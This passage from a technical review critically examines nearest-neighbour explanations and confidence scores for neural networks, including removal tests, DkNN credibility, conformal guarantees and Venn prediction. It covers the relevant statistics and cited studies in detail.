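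Part of this is unsurprising, because the network's $R^2$ is 0.09 higher than the direct linear model's, and an imitation that misses 8% of the variation in the network's output can easily miss most of that advantage. The further drop to 0.67 is harder to explain. If the imitation is the best possible linear one, its squared error exceeds the best linear model's by exactly the amount that a linear correction could remove from the network's own error. Here that would be 0.11 out of 0.13, so adding a linear correction to the network would raise its $R^2$ to 0.98. An $R^2$ that high seems implausible for insurance costs, and some of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

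Eshbaugh's second example doesn't depend on that figure. A network learned to predict California house prices from areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The linear imitation matched the network about equally well in those areas and in the richest 10%, with an $R^2$ of about 0.65 in both. The imitation's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range, but 0.086 smaller in the richest areas, where the network predicted prices poorly.

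These were linear models rather than neighbours, but the same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose a network is 99% accurate and a crude method that compares pixels is 97% accurate. Neighbours whose labels match the network's predictions on 98% of inputs could still be only 97% accurate, no better than the crude method.

### Matching a prediction and having caused it

People often take the neighbours to be the reason for a prediction, for example that the network predicts "cat" because it learned from these particular cats. Checking whether the neighbours' labels match the predicted label can't show whether this is true. If a training set contains 4,500 cats, the five closest to a query may all match the predicted label, even though the network would probably have learned the same thing from the other 4,495.

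One can test it by removing the neighbours from the training set, training the network again, and checking whether the prediction changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this for 500 random test images from each dataset. For each image they removed its k nearest neighbours at the last layer and retrained from scratch. For comparison, they also removed the k examples with the highest estimated influence on the prediction, using a standard approximation called influence functions, for 100 test images. The table gives the share of test images whose predicted label changed:

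| Examples removed | MNIST, neighbours | CIFAR-10, neighbours | CIFAR-10, influential examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | 19% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | 22% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 19% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | 21% |

Removing 20 neighbours didn't change more labels than removing one, as it should have if the neighbours caused the predictions. With 500 images, a rate of about 21% has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the CIFAR-10 figures for neighbours are compatible with a single rate that doesn't depend on k.

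It is also hard to believe that deleting one photograph out of 50,000 changes the predicted label of a fifth of the test images. A network starts with random weights and processes its training images in random order, so two networks trained on identical data will disagree on some inputs. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report how many labels change when they retrain without removing anything, so this randomness alone may explain the changes.

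The losses support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, removing an image's closest neighbours should have increased the loss on that image, but the loss rose for only about 30% of images, and the average fell at every k. The original network seems to have been slightly worse than the typical retrained one, regardless of which neighbours were removed.

The missing control may not require further training, because each retrained network's training set excluded the neighbours of only one test image. Comparing that network's labels for the other 499 images with the original network's would show how often labels change when an image's own neighbours remain in the training set.

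Yadav and Chaudhuri interpret this to mean that the remaining examples usually contain enough information to learn from. They may well be right, but the noise would prevent us from telling.

### How large is retraining noise?

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise directly. They define the effect of a training example $z_j$ on a test example $z$ as the change in loss after retraining without it,

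$$\tau(z_j,z)=\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{\setminus j})-\mathcal{L}(z;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta_{\setminus j}$ are the weights learned with and without $z_j$. Since both sets of weights vary between training runs, so does $\tau$. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each example and ten times without it, and kept the last five versions from every run.

They then tested whether the average effect of each removal differed from zero. When the starting weights varied between runs, the p-value, averaged over all pairs of training and test images, was 0.33 for a three-digit subset of MNIST and 0.69 for a subset of CIFAR-10. So for most pairs, the effect of removing one image was indistinguishable from that of changing the random starting weights. When every run began with the same weights and only the order of the images varied, the average p-value was 0.025 on MNIST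 but still 0.49 on CIFAR-10.

These training sets had only 150 and 500 images, and one image should matter even less among 50,000. The test also treats the 2,500 pairings between the 50 versions trained with the image and the 50 trained without it as independent observations, although they aren't. This makes the p-values too small, so the noise is probably more dominant than it appears from the averages. Nguyen and colleagues did find pairs with a clear and consistent effect, but these were rare.

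Removing more examples or averaging over more runs makes the noise manageable. *Datamodels* (2022) trained many networks on random subsets of the data and fitted, for each test image, a linear function that predicts the output based on which training images were present. It then removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, including by closeness in an embedding, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10. For about half of the test images, removing a particular set of 250 or fewer training images changed the predicted label.

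That experiment also gives some support to the causal reading of neighbours. The training images with the largest weights, positive or negative, mostly looked like the test image, and those with large negative weights were generally similar images from other classes. But ranking training images by fitted weight gives a different list from ranking them by closeness in a network's embedding. On satellite photographs, the weights were consistently better at finding training images taken in nearly the same place as the test image.

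A removal test therefore needs a comparison. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), removing helpful examples raised the test loss, while removing random examples changed it little. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, compare the whole spread of outputs across training runs, because removing an example can change the spread a lot without changing the average. *MAGIC* (2025) instead treats everything about training except the data as fixed, so that the output depends only on which examples the training set includes.

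Another approach is to find the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change the prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) did this for simple text classifiers in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, and often found small sets. The size of the set was related to the predicted probability but provided additional information, since a prediction that depends on a handful of examples is fragile even if its probability is high. Someone contesting a decision could also argue that those examples are mislabelled.

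The search is easy if the nearest-neighbour vote is itself the classifier, as in *Wrapper Boxes* (2023). Suppose the five nearest images are cat, cat, cat, lynx and cat, and the next two are lynxes. Removing the closest cat brings in a lynx and leaves a 3–2 vote for "cat". Removing a second cat brings in another lynx, and "lynx" wins 3–2. Two removals change the label without any retraining. However, the embedding comes from a network that learned from the removed cats, so the count is exact only for the vote.

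### What people infer from the examples

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments on how neighbours affect the people who see them. The 349 participants judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits with or without examples from a twin-system. In both experiments, the examples made the network's mistakes seem more correct. Participants also trusted the classifier less once more than 4% of its classifications were wrong.

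Later work cites these effects from a journal article by Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. People still recognised the mistakes. The examples did not change how people rated correct classifications, so they did not make all classifications look better.

This result follows from how the method works. When a network mistakes a 6 for a 0, a search for neighbours with the predicted label returns the zeros that look most like that 6. These zeros show why the mistake was understandable, but they also make it look more acceptable. Every participant was also an expert on digits.

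According to Keane and Kenny's survey, explanations by example work only if the user knows enough to relate the examples to the query. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this by showing 96 English speakers 21 ordinary digits and 21 digits in the unfamiliar Kannada script, each with three neighbours. Nine classifications in each set were wrong. With the Kannada digits, participants took longer and were worse at recognising both correct and incorrect classifications. Everyone received examples, so the study doesn't measure whether the examples helped.

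Ford and Keane (2025) tried to solve the problem by choosing different neighbours, and tested them in a study where 98 people rated classifications of Kannada digits. Their method builds a typical image of the predicted class by taking the median of each pixel over the class's training images. It then selects the three training images that differ least from this typical image in the regions that matter most for recognising the class. Participants who saw these neighbours gave mistakes lower ratings. They also judged 70% of classifications correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw ordinary twin-system neighbours, and took 12.9 seconds per item instead of 15.7.

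The more helpful examples were further from the query than the ordinary neighbours were, with an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92, but closer to the typical image, at 4.14 against 5.55. A 6 looks more obviously out of place among typical zeros than among zeros that resemble it. Choosing the closest examples, as every fidelity measure in this section assumes, was therefore worse for helping people catch errors.

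Participants didn't seem to notice the improvement. The two groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction, and both found the explanations much less helpful for mistakes than for correct classifications. Ford and Keane see the similar ratings as an advantage, because the typical examples improved people's judgement without increasing their trust in a system they couldn't check. But the study had no group without examples, so it's unclear whether the typical examples helped people to spot errors or only misled them less than ordinary neighbours, which had made mistakes look more correct in the earlier experiments.

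## Deep k-Nearest Neighbours: turning neighbour counts into confidence

When neighbours are retrieved using an ordinary network, the share of them with a given label is a poor estimate of that label's probability. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, tried to get a more meaningful number by comparing each input's neighbours with those of held-out examples. Their method, DkNN, replaces the last step of a trained network and uses the neighbours to choose the label. It also gives two scores, confidence and credibility, which describe how well the training data support that label.

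### From neighbour counts to p-values

The method has five steps:

1. Run every training example through the network and store its embedding at each layer.
2. For a new input $x$, find the $k$ training examples with the closest embeddings at each layer, by cosine similarity.
3. For each candidate label $j$, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count, $\alpha(x,j)$, is the nonconformity of the label.
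4. Compute the same count for every example in a held-out calibration set, using its true label.
5. Give each candidate label a p-value, the share of the $n$ calibration examples whose count is at least as high:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{\#\{i:\alpha(x_i,y_i)\ge\alpha(x,j)\}}{n}.$$

The predicted label is the one with the highest p-value. Credibility is that p-value, and confidence is one minus the second-highest p-value.

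Suppose a network has three layers and $k=5$, so a photograph has 15 neighbours: nine cats, five lynxes and a dog. Of the 20 images in the calibration set, four have at least six neighbours with the wrong label, one has at least ten, and none has 14 or more.

| Candidate label | Neighbours with another label | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Lynx | 10 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Dog | 14 | 0/20 = 0 |

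The prediction is "cat", with a confidence of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.20. The vote share for "cat" is 0.60, but none of these three numbers is the probability that the animal is a cat.

A prediction can have high confidence but low credibility. If an image resembles nothing in the training set and its neighbours are a mixture of classes, every label has a low p-value. Confidence is then high because the second-best label has a low p-value, and credibility is low because the best label does too. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on most inputs and concentrated on credibility.

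### What the guarantee covers

The comparison with held-out examples comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees an error rate for sets of labels. The set for an input contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen level $\varepsilon$. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, state the guarantee as

$$\Pr[\text{the set contains the true label}]\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

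If the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution, the new input's count for its true label is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration counts. It is therefore among the highest 10% about 10% of the time, so removing labels with p-values of 0.1 or less removes the true label at most about 10% of the time. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable.

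The exact guarantee requires adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, which Papernot and McDaniel don't do. The omission makes little difference with 750 calibration examples, where the error rate at $\varepsilon=0.1$ can reach 10.1%, but with the 20 in the example, it could reach 14.3%.

The neighbours can come from the training set, even though a network's embedding fits its training labels too well and so makes the neighbours' votes too unanimous. This affects the calibration examples and new inputs equally, so comparing them accounts for it.

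However, the guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, even a random number. A poor score produces larger prediction sets, and a set that includes every label always contains the correct one. So the guarantee is not evidence that the neighbours are informative.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of patients are healthy. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for healthy patients but contain it only half the time for ill ones, they are still right 95% of the time overall. Vellore and Jha describe the usual remedy, which is to compare each candidate label only with calibration examples of that class. This guarantees the error rate for each class but leaves fewer examples for each comparison.

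### Why a p-value is not the probability of being right

If a classifier never makes a mistake, its credibility is always the p-value of the true label, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from ties. About 5% of inputs then have a credibility below 0.05, even though all of their predicted labels are correct. Low credibility means that few calibration examples had so little support. To get the probability that a label is correct, we would also need to know how often a wrong label has the same support.

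Confidence has a similar problem. Card and colleagues, who use the same two scores, write that one would expect 92% of predictions with 92% confidence to be correct, but their footnote gives only the weaker guarantee for sets. Suppose a task has two classes and, at $\varepsilon=0.08$, half of the inputs get both labels, so their sets are never wrong. The other half get one label each, which means a confidence of at least 92%. These single labels could be wrong 16% of the time without breaking the guarantee, because the overall error rate would still be 8%.

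Held-out data can provide a probability if used differently. A Venn predictor, for example, groups similar held-out examples and counts how often each label is correct.

### Results on ordinary inputs

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). After searching over settings, they used 75 neighbours per layer, with 750 calibration examples for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB.

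DkNN was about as accurate as the network it was built on. It classified 99.1% of the MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the network. On SVHN it reached 90.9% against the network's 90.6%, and on GTSRB 93.6% against 93.4%.

"Deep k-Nearest Neighbours" doesn't report how often the network and the neighbour-based classifier predict the same label. On SVHN, these accuracies would allow them to disagree on as many as 18.5% of images. The full set of neighbours is also too large for a short explanation, since 75 from each of four layers makes 300.

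Papernot and McDaniel give a shorter explanation for a different network, which had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". They retrieved ten neighbouring training images of the predicted class at the last hidden layer. All ten showed basketball players with a similar-looking ball in the air. When they cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became tennis players dressed in white. One could guess from the first set of neighbours that the ball mattered. Cropping the photograph tested that guess, though it may also have removed other relevant details.

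To check calibration, Papernot and McDaniel plotted accuracy against credibility and against the network's softmax probability. They acknowledge that the softmax looks better calibrated on ordinary inputs, but argue in DkNN's favour that the softmax gives nearly everything a probability above 0.8, while credibility uses more of the range. However, a classifier that is right 99% of the time should give most inputs a probability close to 1.

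The original DkNN paper gives no calibration error, but we can calculate a lower bound from a later replication. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method for MNIST with the same settings. DkNN was right on 98.83% of digits, compared with 99.24% for the network, and its mean credibility was 0.66. The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average accuracy and average confidence, so if we read credibility as a probability, the ECE is at least 32%.

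About 55% of the digits had a credibility above 0.9, far more than the 10% expected from an even spread. Ties probably explain this. If every neighbour at every layer has the same label, the count is zero and the p-value is exactly 1. If this happened for 55% of digits and the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, the mean would be 0.65, close to the measured value.

Rejecting predictions with low credibility makes an accurate classifier discard many correct ones. With a cutoff of 0.1, Sitawarin and Wagner's accuracy fell to 91.15%, apparently because they counted rejected digits as errors. We should expect a loss of about this size, because the cutoff can reject up to about 10% of ordinary inputs, and nearly all of those predictions are correct.

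Credibility was more useful for finding labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. In the examples they show, the official label was wrong or the image was ambiguous.

### Unfamiliar and altered inputs

Papernot and McDaniel designed credibility mainly for inputs unlike the training data, where softmax probabilities are often too high. They compared the averages of the two scores:

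| Network trained on | Tested on | Mean softmax probability | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is much lower in every row, but it is also lower on ordinary inputs, so the averages exaggerate its advantage. A fairer comparison sets a cutoff for each score so that both accept the same share of ordinary inputs, then counts how many unfamiliar inputs each accepts.

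Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, did this. Papernot was one of the authors. They set the cutoffs to accept about 96% of ordinary inputs for MNIST and about 90% for the other datasets. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each method accepted, so lower is better:

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
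| MNIST | Clothes | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| Fashion MNIST | Letters | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | Digits | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| SVHN | Traffic signs | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| GTSRB | House numbers | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

DkNN was clearly better than the softmax on Fashion MNIST and SVHN, but worse on MNIST and GTSRB. The large difference that Papernot and McDaniel found between digits and letters disappeared. Results on rotated images were also mixed. DkNN accepted 16.5% of the rotated house numbers while the softmax accepted 53.5%, but DkNN accepted 43.9% of the rotated digits while the softmax accepted 39.9%.

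Like a plain vote share, DkNN ignores how far away the neighbours are. Dziedzic and colleagues demonstrated this with three clusters of artificial points. They placed new points ten standard deviations beyond the centre of one cluster, and both DkNN and the softmax accepted all of them. DkNN did so because the nearest training points all belonged to that cluster and had the same label.

Their own method, p-DkNN, accepted none. It tests whether the input is significantly closer to one class than to others, and rejects inputs too far outside the region that the class occupies. A strict version also rejected 10% of ordinary MNIST digits.

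DkNN also correctly labels some images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. Under one standard attack on MNIST, the network classified 0.7% of images correctly and DkNN 94.4%, but under another, DkNN's accuracy was only 16.8%. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, designed for DkNN, reduced its accuracy to 17.4%, and DkNN gave 28% of the successful attacks a credibility above 0.1.

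### Scores that use distance

A DWAC already computes distances to its training examples, and Card and colleagues use them for credibility. Their nonconformity score for a label is the summed weight of its class with a minus sign:

$$\eta(x,c)=-\sum_i w_i(x)\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=c].$$

Unlike the model's probability, this sum isn't divided by the total weight, so it stays low for an input with no close match in the training data. Comparing it with the sums for the calibration set shows whether it is unusually low.

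Card and colleagues trained a softmax network and a DWAC on Fashion MNIST and tested them on handwritten digits. Both gave most of the digits low credibility, but the DWAC's scores were closer to zero. The difference was larger when they withheld one of Covertype's seven classes from training and tested on it. The mean credibility was 0.9 for the softmax network, scored by its probability, and 0.2 for the DWAC, scored by summed weights. Both figures are p-values, which should average about 0.5 on ordinary inputs, so they are easier to compare than a credibility and a raw softmax probability. The softmax score therefore rated the unknown forest type as more typical than the known ones. Both the model and the score differed in this comparison, but the score probably explains the gap, because Card and colleagues found that a DWAC's ordinary probabilities are also too high on unfamiliar data.

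On ordinary Fashion MNIST images, the summed weights and the probabilities of both models all met the guaranteed error rate. The summed weights were slightly less efficient than the probabilities, producing more sets with several labels and more empty sets.

Vellore and Jha's recent method, CONFIDE, also computes scores from distances. It adapts CONFINE, a 2025 method, to BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that classify text. Using one layer, it divides the average distance to the nearest $k$ examples of the candidate class by the average distance to the nearest $k$ examples of other classes. If these averages are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.25. A lower score means better support. The neighbours come only from training examples that the network classified correctly, but the calibration set keeps its misclassified examples, because removing them would invalidate the guarantee.

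Vellore and Jha report that their largest accuracy gain was 4.09 percentage points, for a very small version of BERT, and they often got better results from early and middle layers than from the last. Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate still don't give a probability for each label. *DANCE* (2026) also produces prediction sets, using neighbours in the embeddings of models that process both images and text. It combines a score based on the neighbours' ranks with one based on their density.

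### Conformity for text

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied DkNN to text, but mostly used a simpler score called "conformity", the share of neighbours across all layers that have the predicted label. Conformity omits DkNN's comparison to held-out examples.

Replacing the softmax with a vote among 75 neighbours per layer changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on six tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive. The stored training examples carry the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, which should make the vote match the network's prediction more often. But the paper reports only accuracy, so we don't know how often the two matched.

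To find which words matter, they deleted each word in turn and measured how far conformity dropped. On film reviews averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 when they measured the drop in softmax probability. The words highlighted using conformity were often more sensible. In sentences with phrases like "terribly impressive", the softmax method usually ranked "terribly" among the most negative words, which the conformity method usually avoided.

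Conformity can produce fewer highlights than softmax probability without being a better measure of uncertainty. Deleting almost any word changes the softmax probability, but changes conformity only if the neighbours' labels change too. Wallace and colleagues note that their method sometimes highlights nothing, for example when a review expresses the same opinion in several ways. They call conformity a better measure of uncertainty, but never compare it with how often predictions are right. Converting conformity to a p-value, as Papernot and McDaniel do, didn't improve the highlighting.

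The neighbours were also less useful as explanations than they had been for images. Wallace and colleagues found no training examples that people could interpret for the film reviews or for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Using neighbours when the network is unsure

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, combined the network's output with a distance-weighted vote of the nearest neighbours at the last layer. In their experiments, they keep the network's label if its highest probability is above a threshold set on validation data. Otherwise they use the label from the neighbours' vote. They also discuss mixing the two probabilities, as Khandelwal and colleagues did for language models, but don't do so in their experiments.

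They tested this on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, using 16 neighbours for SNLI and 64 for the other datasets. HANS combines the last two answers into one. The figures are accuracies:

| Dataset | BERT | BERT with neighbours | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, small sample | 75.7% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI, with edited examples | 70.5% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
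| ANLI, written to cause errors | 47.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS, tests of false shortcuts | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

The largest gain, 3.5 points, is for RoBERTa on ANLI. The neighbours can produce a gain only where their label differs from the network's, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 3.5% of inputs. The threshold was 0.96, so they could overrule predictions to which the network gave a very high probability. Rajani and colleagues don't report whether the neighbours' probabilities, or those of the combined system, were calibrated.

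Disagreement can also expose errors in the training labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a training set of 1,666 examples. For each validation example, they flagged the nearest training example if its label differed from BERT's prediction. Of the flagged examples, 84% were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all the mislabelled examples.

Rajani and colleagues also tested whether frequently retrieved examples matter for training. Removing the 10% that appeared most often as neighbours and retraining reduced BERT's accuracy by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for removing the same number at random, a control that Yadav and Chaudhuri's removal test lacked. The result shows that these examples matter for accuracy overall. Rajani and colleagues also conclude that individual predictions depend on their own neighbours, but they didn't test this.

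## Approximating a transformer with 25 neighbours

Rajani and colleagues used a transformer's neighbours only for inputs on which the transformer was unsure. Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022), in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, used them for every input. They fitted a weighted sum over the 25 nearest training examples to imitate the transformer's output, and predicted with the sum instead of the transformer. They estimated the probability from how often predictions with similar neighbours were right on held-out data.

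### The weighted sum

The embedding comes from *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019), in which Schmaltz derived compact vectors that summarise a deep network's features. Schmaltz and Rasooly added a small layer on top of the transformer. For each word, amino acid or document, this layer outputs a score $z_c$ for every class and a vector $f(x)$ of 1,000 or 2,000 numbers. The full model is the transformer plus this layer.

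The approximation replaces the score for class $c$ with

$$\hat z_c(x)=\beta_c+\sum_{i\in N_{25}(x)} w_i\,\big(\tanh z_c(x_i)+\gamma_c\,\tilde y_{i,c}\big).$$

The weights $w_i$ are proportional to $\exp(-\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2/\eta)$ and sum to one. Each neighbour contributes its score from the full model, which tanh squeezes to between −1 and 1, and its true label $\tilde y_{i,c}$, which is 1 if the neighbour belongs to class $c$ and −1 if it doesn't. The only fitted parameters are $\beta_c$ and $\gamma_c$ for each class and a single temperature $\eta$, which makes five for a task with two classes and seven for a task with three.

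Suppose a film review has two neighbours, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for "positive". The closer neighbour is a positive review with a score of 2, so it contributes 0.6 × (0.96 + 0.5) = 0.88. The other is a negative review that the network misclassified as positive, with a score of 1. It contributes 0.4 × (0.76 − 0.5) = 0.10, so it counts slightly in favour of "positive" even though its label is negative.

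Using the network's predicted labels alongside the true ones makes sense if the aim is to imitate the network, because an input that resembles one of the network's mistakes may well produce the same mistake. Kenny and Keane removed misclassified examples before searching, and Wallace and colleagues replaced true labels with predicted ones. Here, fitting determines the weight given to each kind of label.

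Schmaltz and Rasooly fit the parameters on 10% of the validation data. The loss compares the approximation's scores with the network's, so it depends on the scores' size as well as their order. But they prioritise matching the network's labels. They keep the version with the fewest label disagreements, and whenever a pass through the data brings no improvement, they continue with only the examples on which the labels disagree.

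The formula also limits how well the sum can match the network's probabilities. With two classes, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the scores stay between −2 and 2, so the highest possible probability is 0.98, while the network's probability can come arbitrarily close to 1. A larger $\gamma$ raises the limit. Schmaltz and Rasooly don't report how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

### How closely it follows the network

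The four tasks are predicting the local structure of a protein at each amino acid, finding grammatical errors, and judging whether film reviews and tweets are positive. The classifier for tweets learned only from film reviews, and the grammar test adds news articles to the kind of student essays used in training. The grammar row gives an F-score that penalises false alarms more than missed errors, and the other rows give accuracy:

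| Test data | Full model | 25 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins (TS115) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Proteins (CASP12) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Film reviews | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Tweets | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Essays and news | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The approximation does at least as well as the network everywhere, which Schmaltz and Rasooly take as a reason to use it instead. The sum then accounts exactly for the prediction, but each neighbour's contribution includes a network score that the neighbours don't explain.

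On the TS115 proteins, however, the approximation and the network could disagree on as many as 46% of amino acids. Schmaltz and Rasooly count the disagreements during fitting but don't report the number. They say only that the approximation reproduces "the vast majority" of predictions, and that the disagreements tend to occur where the network is unreliable.

That last finding must hold for any two equally accurate classifiers. When they disagree on an input, at most one of them is right. Each must also be right on the same number of these inputs, or their accuracies would differ. So the network is wrong on at least half of the disagreements, even if it is right on 93% of all inputs. A disagreement is a useful warning, but an equally accurate second network would give a similar one.

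### Runs of matching neighbours

Schmaltz and Rasooly use a count, $q$, instead of the vote share. Starting from the closest neighbour, they count how many in a row have the predicted label and also received that label from the network. The count stops at the first neighbour that fails either condition. If the prediction is cat and the closest neighbours are labelled cat, cat, cat, lynx, cat, then $q$ is at most 3. If the lynx came first, $q$ would be 0, even if the other 24 neighbours were all cats.

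They also record the distance $d$ to the nearest training example. On the validation data for proteins, the run separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones very well:

| Matching run | Share of amino acids | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 57% |
| 1 to 24 | 54% | about 75% |
| 25 | 24% | 96% |

The middle row can be calculated from the other two rows and the overall accuracy of 76%. In the bottom row, the vote share for the predicted label is 100% on every input, which is four points above that row's accuracy.

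Accuracy depends much less on distance once the run is known. It was 82% for amino acids close to the training data and 70% for those further away, but among those with a full run it was 96% and 94% respectively.

The remaining errors can be very confident. Accuracy was 90% among amino acids that really belonged to a "strand", had a full run and lay further from the training data, but a tenth of this group received a probability of 0.04 or less for the correct label. All 25 of their neighbours had agreed on the wrong label, and nothing in the weighted sum could have revealed the error.

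### Venn prediction

A Venn predictor assigns the input to a category, finds the held-out examples in that category, and calculates the probability of each label from how often it occurs among them. Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov introduced the idea in 2003, and others used nearest neighbours to define the categories before Schmaltz and Rasooly did. In Schmaltz and Rasooly's version, a category contains the held-out examples with the same predicted label, the same matching run and a similar distance to the training data.

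Suppose a new photograph's 25 nearest neighbours are all cats, and its category contains 19 held-out photographs, 18 of which show cats. The predictor adds the new photograph to the category twice, once as a cat and once as not a cat. The frequency of cats is 19/20, or 0.95, in the first case and 18/20, or 0.90, in the second. The predictor outputs both numbers, whereas the vote share would have been 1.

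If the examples are independent draws from the same source, one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated. When the new photograph is given its correct label, it is one of 20 interchangeable photographs, so the chance that it shows a cat is the share of cats among them. The gap between the two numbers is wider when the category is smaller. A category with four held-out photographs, all of cats, would give 0.80 and 1.

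Schmaltz and Rasooly use the lower number for selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Their system accepts a prediction if the lower number is at least 0.9 and rejects it otherwise. An earlier conformal step, applied separately to each category and class, removes predictions with more than one plausible label.

The calibration theorem doesn't quite guarantee that at least 90% of the accepted predictions will be right on average, though they argue that this follows directly from it. Which of the two numbers is calibrated depends on the unknown answer. Suppose the predictions in some category are right 80% of the time, and the category has nine held-out examples. There is a 13% chance that the predictions for all nine are right. If they are, the lower number is 0.90, and the system accepts new predictions from this category even though they are still right only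 80% of the time.

Luck on this scale is very unlikely in large categories. Schmaltz and Rasooly normally reject an input unless there are at least 1,000 comparable held-out examples of every class. With 1,000 examples, a frequency near 0.9 has a standard error of about one percentage point. For the grammar task they lowered the minimum to 100, which raises the standard error to three points.

They add a safeguard for unfamiliar inputs. When the predictor adds an input whose embedding is unlike those of the held-out examples in its category, it counts that input as more than one example. In the example above, a weight of 3 would lower the smaller number from 0.90 to 18/22, or 0.82, and the system would reject the photograph.

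### What the system gives up

The table compares the Venn predictor with adaptive prediction sets (APS), both with a 90% target. APS is a standard conformal method that accepts a prediction when its set contains a single label.

| Test data | Accuracy without selection | Accepted, Venn | Accuracy, Venn | Accepted, APS | Accuracy, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins (TS115) | 77% | 24% | 96% | 48% | 90% |
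| Proteins (CASP12) | 71% | 16% | 93% | 36% | 85% |
| Film reviews | 93% | 76% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Tweets | 79% | 29% | 95% | 61% | 86% |
| Essays and news | 93% | 5% | 99% | 83% | 94% |

On film reviews, the selection was unnecessary because accepting every review would have met the target. The Venn predictor still rejected 24% of them, and APS did better on both counts. There was more reason for the extra caution on the other datasets.

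The overall accuracy on the grammar task is misleading, since only 7% of the words contain an error. APS correctly labelled 34% of the errors among the words it accepted. The Venn predictor raised this to 92%, but it accepted only one word in twenty, and very few of those contained errors. On the CASP12 proteins, it slightly missed the target for two of the three classes, with accuracies of 87% and 89%, though the misses could be due to chance.

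Other methods sometimes came close to the Venn predictor. For example, a conformal method that gives more weight to nearby held-out examples nearly matched it on the tweets, accepting 28% of them with 94% accuracy, but did badly on grammatical errors.

It is also unclear how much the Venn step adds to the matching run. Nearly all of the accepted inputs had 25 matching neighbours. On the TS115 proteins, the system accepted 24% of amino acids with 96% accuracy, the same figures as for a full run in the validation data. A rule that accepts an input whenever all 25 neighbours match might therefore do about as well, at least on familiar data. Finding out that the rule is right 96% of the time would still require held-out examples.

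### Similarity-Distance-Magnitude estimators

In later work, the neighbours no longer choose the label and only adjust the confidence in it. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, dropped the 25-neighbour sum and put the run and the distance directly into the softmax function. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, presents a simpler version with the same formula:

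$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}}{\sum_j (2+q)^{\,d\,z_j}}.$$

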